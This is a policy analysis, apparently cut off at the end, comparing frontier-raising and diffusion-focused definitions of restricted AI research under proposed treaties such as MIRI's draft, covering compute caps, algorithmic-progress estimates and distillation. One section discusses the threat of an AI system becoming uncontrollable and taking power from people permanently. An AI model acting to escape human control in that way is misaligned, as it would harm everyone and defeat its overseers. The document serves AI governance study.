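# Frontier-raising and diffusion-focused definitions of restricted AI research

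## Why an agreement would restrict research, and two ways to define it

Some researchers who worry about the dangers of very capable AI have proposed international agreements that would halt its development until people know how to continue safely. The most developed proposal starts by restricting computing power, because AI chips are expensive, specialised and possible to count. It also restricts research, so it needs a definition that lets a university or a company tell which of its projects the agreement covers. The definition could cover research that raises the best capability anyone can achieve, or research that lets more actors reach a capability that some already have. The choice matters most for distillation, a common technique that one definition seems to restrict and the other seems to allow.

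No such agreement is in force, and the main texts are drafts by researchers. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

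The nearest equivalent among governments is a pair of proposals in the US Congress. A bill described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Representative Ro Khanna plans another bill, which would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

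### Training compute and the cap

A developer trains a model by running it on large amounts of data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. A compute cap is a limit in an agreement on the training compute of any one model.

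Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. Anyone may train a model below 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and is monitored, and above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Some existing models were therefore trained with more compute than the cap would allow, but companies could keep running them.

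The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

### Why a cap alone is not enough

Compute is only one of the three ingredients of AI capability that Scher (2026) names in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, along with algorithms and data. Better training methods or better training data yield a more capable model from the same amount of compute. This is called algorithmic progress, a term that covers improvements in data as well as in methods.

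Algorithmic progress has been fast. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties sign, ten times the cap, requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Early in the third year it falls below the cap without anyone breaking a rule. A developer who trains right at the cap also benefits. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what required 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start (3⁵ = 243).

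A drafter could respond by lowering the cap every year, and the MIRI draft lets a technical body change the thresholds. But to give the same assurance, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold a year, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. By MIRI's figures, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, which makes the limit of 16 H100s equal to about 48 to 160 home computers. Shrinking threefold a year, the limit would reach a single home computer in about four years. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

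They have two further worries. First, an average rate of progress hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 according to the same 2024 estimate, so a single idea brought around two years of ordinary progress. Second, a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods do, and a cap chosen for current methods would then hardly restrict it.

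The threefold figure is a historical average from years when developers were also training ever larger models, so it may not hold under a cap. Scher cites work by Gundlach and others (2025) finding that several of the most important innovations brought different benefits at small and large scales. If the largest gains come mainly in large training runs, progress under a cap could be much slower than the historical average.

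Progress would probably not stop, though. Scher also cites a study by Peter Barnett (2025) of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Experiments of that size fall below every threshold in the MIRI draft, so the cap would not restrict them. Slower progress would give the parties more years before the cap became ineffective, but they would still need some rule about the research itself for the halt to last decades.

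### Restricted research

Restricted research is research that an agreement either places under monitoring or forbids. Monitored research is called controlled, and scientists may do it but must open it to review. Forbidden research is called prohibited, and under the MIRI draft the parties may not conduct, fund, teach or publish it. An international technical body would sort projects into the two tiers and could move the boundary as the field changed. Usage is not quite settled, since in the 2026 paper Scher applies "restricted research" only to the forbidden tier.

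Scher and colleagues at MIRI call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they include it in their plan only because they think a lasting halt requires it. They would not restrict application-specific work, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, and they hope the damage outside AI will be negligible. Within AI, they expect the restriction to be "somewhat broad". How broad depends on the definition, and a careless one could stop many harmless projects along with the dangerous ones.

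### The two definitions

Algorithmic progress does two things at once. A developer at the cap gets a better model than before, and a developer with less money reaches a level that used to be too expensive. A drafter can aim the restriction at either effect:

- Under a **frontier-raising definition**, the agreement restricts research if it would raise the best capability any actor can achieve. That best capability, at a given time, is the frontier.
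- Under a **diffusion-focused definition**, the agreement restricts research if it would let more actors reach a given capability.

Both concerns appear in MIRI's own material. The MIRI Technical Governance Team announced the draft by writing that it "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", which is close to the first definition. But the argument about home computers is about diffusion. That scenario is frightening because so many people could train a dangerous model, whether or not the best model in the world has improved.

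For a lot of research, the choice of definition makes no difference. A training method that is three times as efficient at every scale improves the best model and makes every lesser one cheaper to train, so both definitions cover it. A method that helps only in the very largest runs falls under the frontier-raising definition but not the diffusion-focused one. Distillation seems to be covered only by the diffusion-focused definition.

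In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company has a large model that answers customers' questions well but costs a lot to run. Its engineers collect many of the large model's answers and train a much smaller model to give similar ones. The small model is nearly as good at the job and far cheaper to run. This is ordinary practice. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article about US policy on distillation, lists model compression and academic research among the technique's legitimate uses.

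Now suppose the engineers are working on a better way to distil, and "frontier" means the best existing model. The student model comes out slightly worse than the existing teacher model, so the frontier has not moved and the frontier-raising definition allows the work. The diffusion-focused definition restricts the work if it lets more actors reach the student's level. This would happen if, for example, a rival used to need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach that level but needs only 10²³ with the new method and a supply of the teacher's answers (the figures are invented).

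Diffusion is already a concern. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported a complaint by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. According to Huxiu, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had sent Claude some 16 million requests, apparently to gather training material. Anthropic is describing its own competitors and has an obvious interest in the matter, but its account at least shows why a government might care about distillation even if no student model ever overtook its teacher.

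The two definitions differ less clearly on distillation research than the example suggests. "Frontier" can also mean the best model that anyone could train under the agreement's limits. Under the MIRI draft, a teacher trained before the agreement with 10²⁵ FLOP or more would remain in use, and a student that learned from it might outperform anything a developer could train from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation research could then raise the frontier in this second sense. And if the company keeps the teacher, the student and the method to itself, it is not obvious that the research brings anyone else closer to the frontier.

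### Researching, using and releasing

Part of the confusion arises because people use "distillation" to mean researching a method, applying it, or, loosely, releasing the resulting model. An agreement could allow one of these and forbid another.

Engineers who try several ways of selecting a teacher model's answers and compare the resulting student models are doing research. A team that follows a known recipe to make its own small model is training a model without doing research. The MIRI draft covers the first activity in its article on research and the second under its compute thresholds. Both rules apply to training runs large enough to need monitoring, because inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods. A novel method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

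Scher expects that under an agreement, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up frontier capabilities research but could still serve their existing models to customers. A ban on research into new AI methods would therefore still allow companies to sell AI products, though the products would stop improving in the ways the ban covers.

The company in the example can keep its small model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the parameters. Publishing them would make it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further, and the company would have no practical way to recall the copies. Scher treats rules and norms about releasing parameters and the monitoring of research as separate measures against proliferation. Publishing a paper about the method would spread knowledge of how to build the model without releasing the model itself.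 The MIRI draft's article on research bans sharing prohibited research, including by publishing it.

Drafters who favour the diffusion-focused definition also need a rule on model release. A company could distil a strong model with a technique that is years old and publish the parameters, giving the capability to thousands of people who have no training budget. This would involve no research, so a restriction on research would not prevent it.

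The line between research and use is also becoming harder to draw, because AI models now do some of the research. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for everyday use to bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A company that only served an existing model might then carry out restricted research at a customer's request, so the agreement would have to cover what people ask models to do as well as what scientists do themselves.

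## Stating the two tests precisely

Both definitions depend on how research changes what a developer gets for its money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this relationship, and a drafter can use it to state both definitions exactly.

### From money to performance

A developer invests i dollars in training a model. Chip prices determine how much compute the money buys, and the developer's methods determine how good a model comes out. Pilz and colleagues write the two steps as functions:

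- b = fₕ(i), where b is the compute budget in FLOP and fₕ is the price performance of the hardware.
- p = fₐ(b), where p is the performance of the finished model and fₐ is algorithmic efficiency.

Substituting fₕ into fₐ gives p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is a kind of problem the model can solve, such as writing working code. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a capability when its performance passes some level.

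Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time. A given level of performance then takes less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the **access effect**, and a given investment buys more performance, which they call the **performance effect**. On a graph of performance (vertical) against investment (horizontal), the curve moves up and to the left.

Image recognition shows how the two functions combine. Training a model to score 93% on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of about 40. Together, they would cut it by a factor of about 160, close to the actual 200-fold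 fall.

A restriction on AI methods affects only fₐ. Cheaper chips don't change fₐ, but they give everyone a bigger compute budget, so they also let more actors reach a capability. Scher and colleagues address this separately by including chip fabrication and the design of more efficient AI chips in the research their draft restricts. The tests below measure budgets in FLOP to separate the effects of better methods from those of cheaper chips.

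### Why the two effects usually come together

Pilz and colleagues took much of their model from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had asked what would happen if AI needed less data. Suppose that a system trained on a quantity of data d reaches performance f(d), and that more data always helps. A more data-efficient method then works as if the developer had more data than it really has:

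f_efficient(d) = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d for every d.

Both effects follow from that one condition. Performance improves because g(d) is more than d and more data always helps, so f(g(d)) > f(d). For the access effect, Tucker and colleagues also assume that g is continuous, which means that g(d′) is still at least d for some smaller quantity d′. A developer with only d′ can therefore match the performance that used to require d.

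The same argument works for compute. Here g(b) is effective compute, the compute that the old methods would need to match the new result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. This does not make the model ten times as good, because each further increase in compute usually brings a smaller improvement.

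The condition includes the words "for every d", so both definitions cover a method that helps at every budget, and they can differ only on research that helps at some budgets but not others.

### The two tests

Take all the actors who could train a model, and call their compute budgets b₁, b₂ and so on. Three quantities describe their situation:

- The frontier is the highest value of fₐ(b) over all the actors.
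- The entry cost b∗(c) is the smallest budget b for which fₐ(b) reaches capability c.
- N(c) is the number of actors whose budget is at least b∗(c).

Research that improves fₐ is **frontier-raising** if it raises the highest performance over all actors. It is **diffusing** if it lowers b∗(c) for some capability c, so that N(c) can grow.

A 2025 post from MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, draws nearly the same distinction to measure progress. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate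 how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them, which they usually do by training a series of small models and extrapolating.

### A worked example

A hypothetical world has 1,111 actors and no compute cap. One actor has a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten have 10²⁵, a hundred have 10²⁴ and a thousand have 10²³. Capability C takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so 11 actors can reach it. The table shows what three research results would do. All the figures are illustrative.

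| Research result | Frontier (effective FLOP) | Entry cost of C (FLOP) | Actors able to reach C | Frontier-raising? | Diffusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 11 | – | – |
| Tenfold efficiency gain at every budget | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 111 | Yes | Yes |
| Copying an existing model at a hundredth of the compute, never beyond the teacher | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 1,111 | No | Yes |
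| Tenfold gain that works only at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 11 | Yes | No |

The copying method is an idealised form of distillation. The hundredfold saving is invented but not absurd. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The table understates how much copying would narrow the gap between actors. An actor with 10²⁴ FLOP could match the best model, since 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶. The number of actors at the frontier would rise from 1 to 111 without the frontier moving.

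Pilz and colleagues describe something similar when they discuss performance ceilings. Computer programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and everyone else catches up. A ceiling weakens the performance effect but leaves the access effect unchanged. The teacher's performance is such a ceiling for a student model, but unlike the permanent ceiling on reading digits, it rises whenever somebody trains a better teacher.

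Two details of the diffusion test need care. The first is whether to judge a method by the entry cost or by the number of actors who can reach C. If a method doubles efficiency at every budget, the entry cost of C falls to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No actor in the example has a budget between that and 10²⁵, so the number able to reach C stays at 11. Three more such discoveries lower the entry cost to about 6 × 10²³, and a hundred new actors can reach C. A test that counted actors would restrict only the fourth discovery, although each of the four doubled efficiency. Judging by the entry cost avoids this and doesn't require knowing every actor's budget.

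The diffusion test also has to specify which capabilities count. Suppose capability D takes 10²⁷ FLOP with existing methods, which nobody can reach. The gain that works only at 10²⁶ FLOP would let one actor reach D. Going from none to one is an increase, so a literal reading of "lets more actors reach a given capability" would restrict this research too, and the diffusion-focused definition would cover everything the frontier-raising one covers. To keep the two definitions distinct, a drafter has to limit the diffusion test to capabilities that at least one actor already has.

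Even then, the two are connected over time. Pilz and colleagues follow a hypothetical Capability X through repeated gains in efficiency. At first no one has it, then the largest investor gets it, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. A frontier-raising discovery may not spread any capability at first, but it creates one that later discoveries can spread.

### Which frontier?

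Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, but lets people keep using existing models. In the example, the best existing model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. The best model anyone may still train has 10²⁴, so the two senses of "frontier" differ by a factor of 100.

A real agreement would face the same gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded their cap in mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using them. To prevent large modifications, they would instead allow at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement.

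Under the cap, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could use the copying method to reproduce the best existing model. If the frontier means the best existing model, the research does not raise it, because that model would be no better than before. But the research would raise the best trainable model a hundredfold in effective compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is frontier-raising by that definition.

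There is a case for comparing research with the best existing model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar regime in which people may keep running existing models because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If that judgement is right, another model of the same quality doesn't add a new kind of danger. An assessor can also test existing models directly, whereas the best trainable model may not exist yet if nobody has done the best possible run at the cap.

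A problem with this standard is that it also permits ordinary efficiency research. A tenfold gain at every budget would raise the best trainable model to 10²⁵ effective FLOP, still well short of the best existing one. Capped runs would catch up with the old models only after a hundredfold gain, which would take a little over four years at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume. An exception is research on further training of old models, which could improve the best existing model immediately.

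Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly to provide "a buffer against algorithmic progress". If the standard is the best existing model, researchers could legally use up the whole buffer through a series of small improvements. Each project would pass until one finally took a capped run past the old models. A drafter who prefers this standard would therefore need to judge accumulated gains as well as single projects. Using the best trainable model as the standard avoids this problem, but it also restricts work that only recreates what people can already use.

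With distillation, the best trainable model also depends on which copying methods people already know. If known methods can copy a model with a tenth of the compute, the best trainable model on the day of signing is already at 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and the hundredfold method raises it only tenfold. If known methods can already copy with a hundredth of the compute, a developer at the cap can match the best existing model from the start, so the two frontiers are the same. A method that needs even less compute then raises neither frontier and only lowers the compute needed to reach it.

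### What the model leaves out

Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that every actor's investment stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from new methods, and that actors have only the capabilities of models they trained themselves. They relax these three simplifying assumptions later in the paper. They also assume that everyone has enough data. Each of these assumptions affects how far an assessor can trust the numbers in a table like the one above.

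**Talent.** A large training run needs skilled engineers as well as chips. Scher thinks the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The core group may be far smaller. The MIRI draft cites David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. Many of the 1,111 actors in the example would probably fail to reach C even with enough compute. A tool that let less skilled teams use an old method would bring more actors to C without changing the FLOP needed to reach it.

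**Secrecy.** Companies don't share everything they discover. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Suppose the richest actor in the example finds the tenfold gain and keeps it secret. The frontier rises to 10²⁷ effective FLOP, but the number of actors who can reach C stays at 11. If the actor published the discovery, that number would rise to 111.

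A drafter therefore has to decide whether the diffusion test should assume that everyone has the method or take into account the developer's plans for it. Under the second version, a company could escape the restriction by promising to keep the method secret. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect, so such a promise might not stop the method from spreading. The first version is safer, but it restricts some research that would never have spread.

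**Data.** The essential data for copying a model are the teacher's answers. In the example, the compute needed for entry is 10²³ FLOP only for actors who can get those answers. If the teacher's owner cut off every copier before they had collected enough of them, the compute needed would return to 10²⁵ FLOP and the number of actors to 11. The 10²³ figure also leaves out the 10²⁶ FLOP that someone else used to train the teacher. This is reasonable when the teacher already exists, but copying takes so little compute only after someone has done that training.

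**Compute for running a model.** According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Most actors with enough chips to train a model could therefore also run it. But many current models do better when they use more compute to work through a problem, so performance depends on both training and running compute, and the formula includes only training compute. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that training compute was a good proxy for cost only until these reasoning models appeared. Two actors that use the same amount of training compute could now get quite different results. Barnett expects that if dangerous capabilities take a great deal of compute to run, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

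An actor can also get a capability without training a model, by paying to use a company's model, downloading an open-weight one, or stealing the parameters of a closed one. Barnett estimates that the leading open models are around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

If the richest actor in the example published its model's weights, everyone with a few suitable chips would have capability C, but training a model with C would still take at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Research that then reduced the compute needed would meet the formal test for diffusion while giving C to almost nobody new. A diffusion-focused definition therefore matters mostly for capabilities beyond those of the best open-weight model.

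## Deciding which danger the definition should address

Which of the two tests an agreement should use depends on what its parties want to prevent. People who favour restricting AI research mostly fear either an AI system that nobody can control or many people using AI to do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon.

### A single uncontrollable system

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft mainly to address the danger that an AI system could become capable enough to take power away from people permanently. They think this would plausibly lead to human extinction, and nobody could reverse it. They also list many ways in which people could misuse AI or suffer from its effects, including wars, cyberattacks and economic collapse, but they consider these less serious because humanity could probably survive them.

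The number of developers who could build such a system hardly matters for this danger, because one is enough. That one would probably have a very large training budget, since Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest investors to reach dangerous capabilities first. A drafter worried about this danger wants the best model to stop getting better, and the frontier-raising definition restricts the research that would improve it.

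It also matters that the restriction comes before the first dangerous model. Training leaves many copies of a model's parameters on different chips, along with versions saved earlier in the run. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once such a model exists, governments would have to police AI use as well as training, and use is much harder to police.

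From this point of view, a distillation method that only reproduces existing models looks harmless as long as those models are safe, because it gives more people access to models that were never going to escape human control.

The argument is convincing only to someone who thinks an uncontrollable system is a real possibility, and experts disagree about this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest thought it less likely, but they might still worry about misuse.

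### Many people with a known capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with "frontier targets" from those with "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI has a frontier target, and can watch the few largest training runs. If it worries instead about novices making smallpox in a garage, it has to think about one fixed level of capability, which may be extremely expensive to reach at first but soon becomes cheap.

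The risk of misuse grows with each additional actor who can train a model with a dangerous capability. Suppose each such actor has a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of using the capability for a catastrophic attack, independently of the others. With N actors, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. In the previous section's worked example, research raised the number of actors who could reach capability C from 11 to 111 or 1,111. The yearly chance of an attack would then rise from about 1% to about 11% or 67%, even if the best model in the world never improved.

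A frontier-raising definition does not address this increase, and it comes too late if the dangerous capability already exists. The diffusion-focused definition fits this danger much better because it restricts research that lowers the cost of joining the 11.

Some holders are more dangerous than others. The first few are probably large companies with a reputation to protect and a government watching them, while the next thousand may include a terrorist group. This strengthens the case for caring about diffusion, and it means a count of holders understates the effect of a fall in entry cost.

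### How falling entry costs join the two dangers

A drafter who cares only about an uncontrollable system still has a reason to care about entry costs. As methods improve, the training run for such a system could fall below the compute cap and eventually become small enough for clusters that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

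As with misuse, the risk here grows with the number of developers who can afford the training run, because one developer who does not believe in the danger or does not care is enough to cause harm. Governments can talk to every developer when there are only a handful, but not when there are thousands.

The two worries still concern different capabilities. Someone who fears misuse wants to keep capabilities that existing models already have expensive to reproduce, while someone who fears an uncontrollable system wants to keep capabilities that no model has yet expensive to develop. The cost falls at different rates in the two cases.

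### How fast the cost falls

According to Barnett, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The ends of this range come from studies that measured different things.

The lower figure, which the MIRI draft relies on, is older and comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results on standard collections of text for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data, allowing both to count for more each year as methods improved. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold reduction each year.

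This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the first author, called that assumption clearly false in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The essay also describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill, according to which the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

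The upper figure measures catch-up, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability after somebody has reached it. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and chose several score levels on an index that combines ten tests. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data fell about 60-fold.

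The lines differ widely. At one level the compute fell about twofold a year, and at another about 30,000-fold, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally. A critic in the comments suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high average. When Scher removed both, the average was 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, but still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

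Progress at the frontier is slower by most estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by a team that again included Ho, puts models on a single capability scale and relates a model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives the yearly fall in the logarithm of the compute needed, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. That factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama family the team used to estimate k.

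The same study gives a rough idea of what a cap on compute would do by itself. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If that is right, the best models would keep improving at a little over half their recent speed under a cap with no restriction on research.

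A separate calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimates how much total growth in compute and methods would explain the increase in task length, then subtracts the growth in compute. The remainder, about 3.5-fold a year, includes post-training, so post-training alone does not explain why Scher's figures are so much higher. However, the calculation relies on only two model families to estimate how much compute contributes.

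### How far distillation enters the estimates

Distillation explains some of the gap between catch-up and frontier progress. Efficiency estimates usually include the student model's compute but not the teacher's, which makes the methods look more efficient than they would be without a teacher.

*Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because the estimate is meant to show how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and distilled models also benefit from compute used for the teacher model. Scher includes them in his measure of catch-up because he thinks developers will use existing models to train new ones unless somebody prevents it.

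Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but neither is easy to carry out because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. According to Scher, *Rosetta Stone* reports similar results in an appendix that includes distilled models. Followers also benefit from knowing that the capability is achievable, and they may have learned how the leader did it.

Ho's 2026 best guess for Epoch AI is 10-fold a year, which is between the two groups, and Ho gives an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate accounts for post-training, and Ho thinks distillation and synthetic data (model-generated training data) probably caused much of the progress.

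The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the compute needed for a capability to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, to 10²² FLOP, where monitoring stops. This 100-fold fall takes log 100 / log r years at a rate of r times a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Distillation | Fall per year | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Not considered | 3× | 4.2 years |
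| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Best models, mostly pre-training | Left out | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | Treated as one cause of progress | 10× | 2.0 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Included | 16× | 1.7 years |
| The same, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Included | 60× | 1.1 years |

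The parties have only about four years at the slowest rate. At the fastest, they have little more than one year, which is less time than governments usually need to renegotiate an agreement.

However, the faster rates apply only to capabilities that some model already has, and nobody can distil an uncontrollable superintelligence before one exists. The estimates of 3 to 6 times a year are therefore probably a better guide to how quickly that danger moves towards the cap, and Scher's estimates a better guide for misuse.

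Distillation research looks far more serious to a drafter who fears misuse than to one who fears an uncontrollable system. The second drafter has reason to restrict it mainly where older teacher models above the cap could help new models at the cap perform better than their developers could otherwise make them.

### Whether progress would continue at these rates under a cap

These rates may not hold under a cap, since some advances help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew about fourfold with scale alone.

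The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from larger runs rather than new discoveries. A compute cap would stop that part of the progress. But they extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho also notes that models improved in the year before it appeared without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

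Researchers would also adapt to the cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who have enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. It also suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

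Gains at small scale are the ones that lower entry costs. Under a cap on training scale, they are also the only way to improve the best model anyone can legally train. A cap might therefore slow progress overall while shifting more of it into research that both definitions have reason to cover.

### The nuclear precedent

Arms control specialists have long distinguished between two kinds of nuclear proliferation. Vertical proliferation, in which states with nuclear weapons get more or better ones, resembles a rising frontier. Horizontal proliferation, in which more states get nuclear weapons, resembles diffusion.

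Governments dealt with vertical and horizontal proliferation mostly in separate treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Without tests, a nuclear power finds it hard to trust an advanced new warhead design. A test ban hinders newcomers too, but less reliably. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims at horizontal proliferation, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

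Uranium enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to distillation. A state needs highly enriched uranium for one type of bomb. Gas centrifuges produce it with far less electricity than the older gaseous diffusion plants, and in smaller buildings that are easier to hide. The resulting bomb is no more powerful, but more states can afford to make one. Research on centrifuges would be allowed under a frontier-raising definition but would be among the first things to restrict under a diffusion-focused one.

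Toner asks readers to imagine that this kind of progress had never stopped, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is like that imaginary technology. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

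AI chips are a partial equivalent, but the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling, so the comparison gets weaker every year the research continues. A supporter of restrictions can see this as a reason to restrict the research, while Toner concludes that another strategy is needed.

### Fairness and lost benefits

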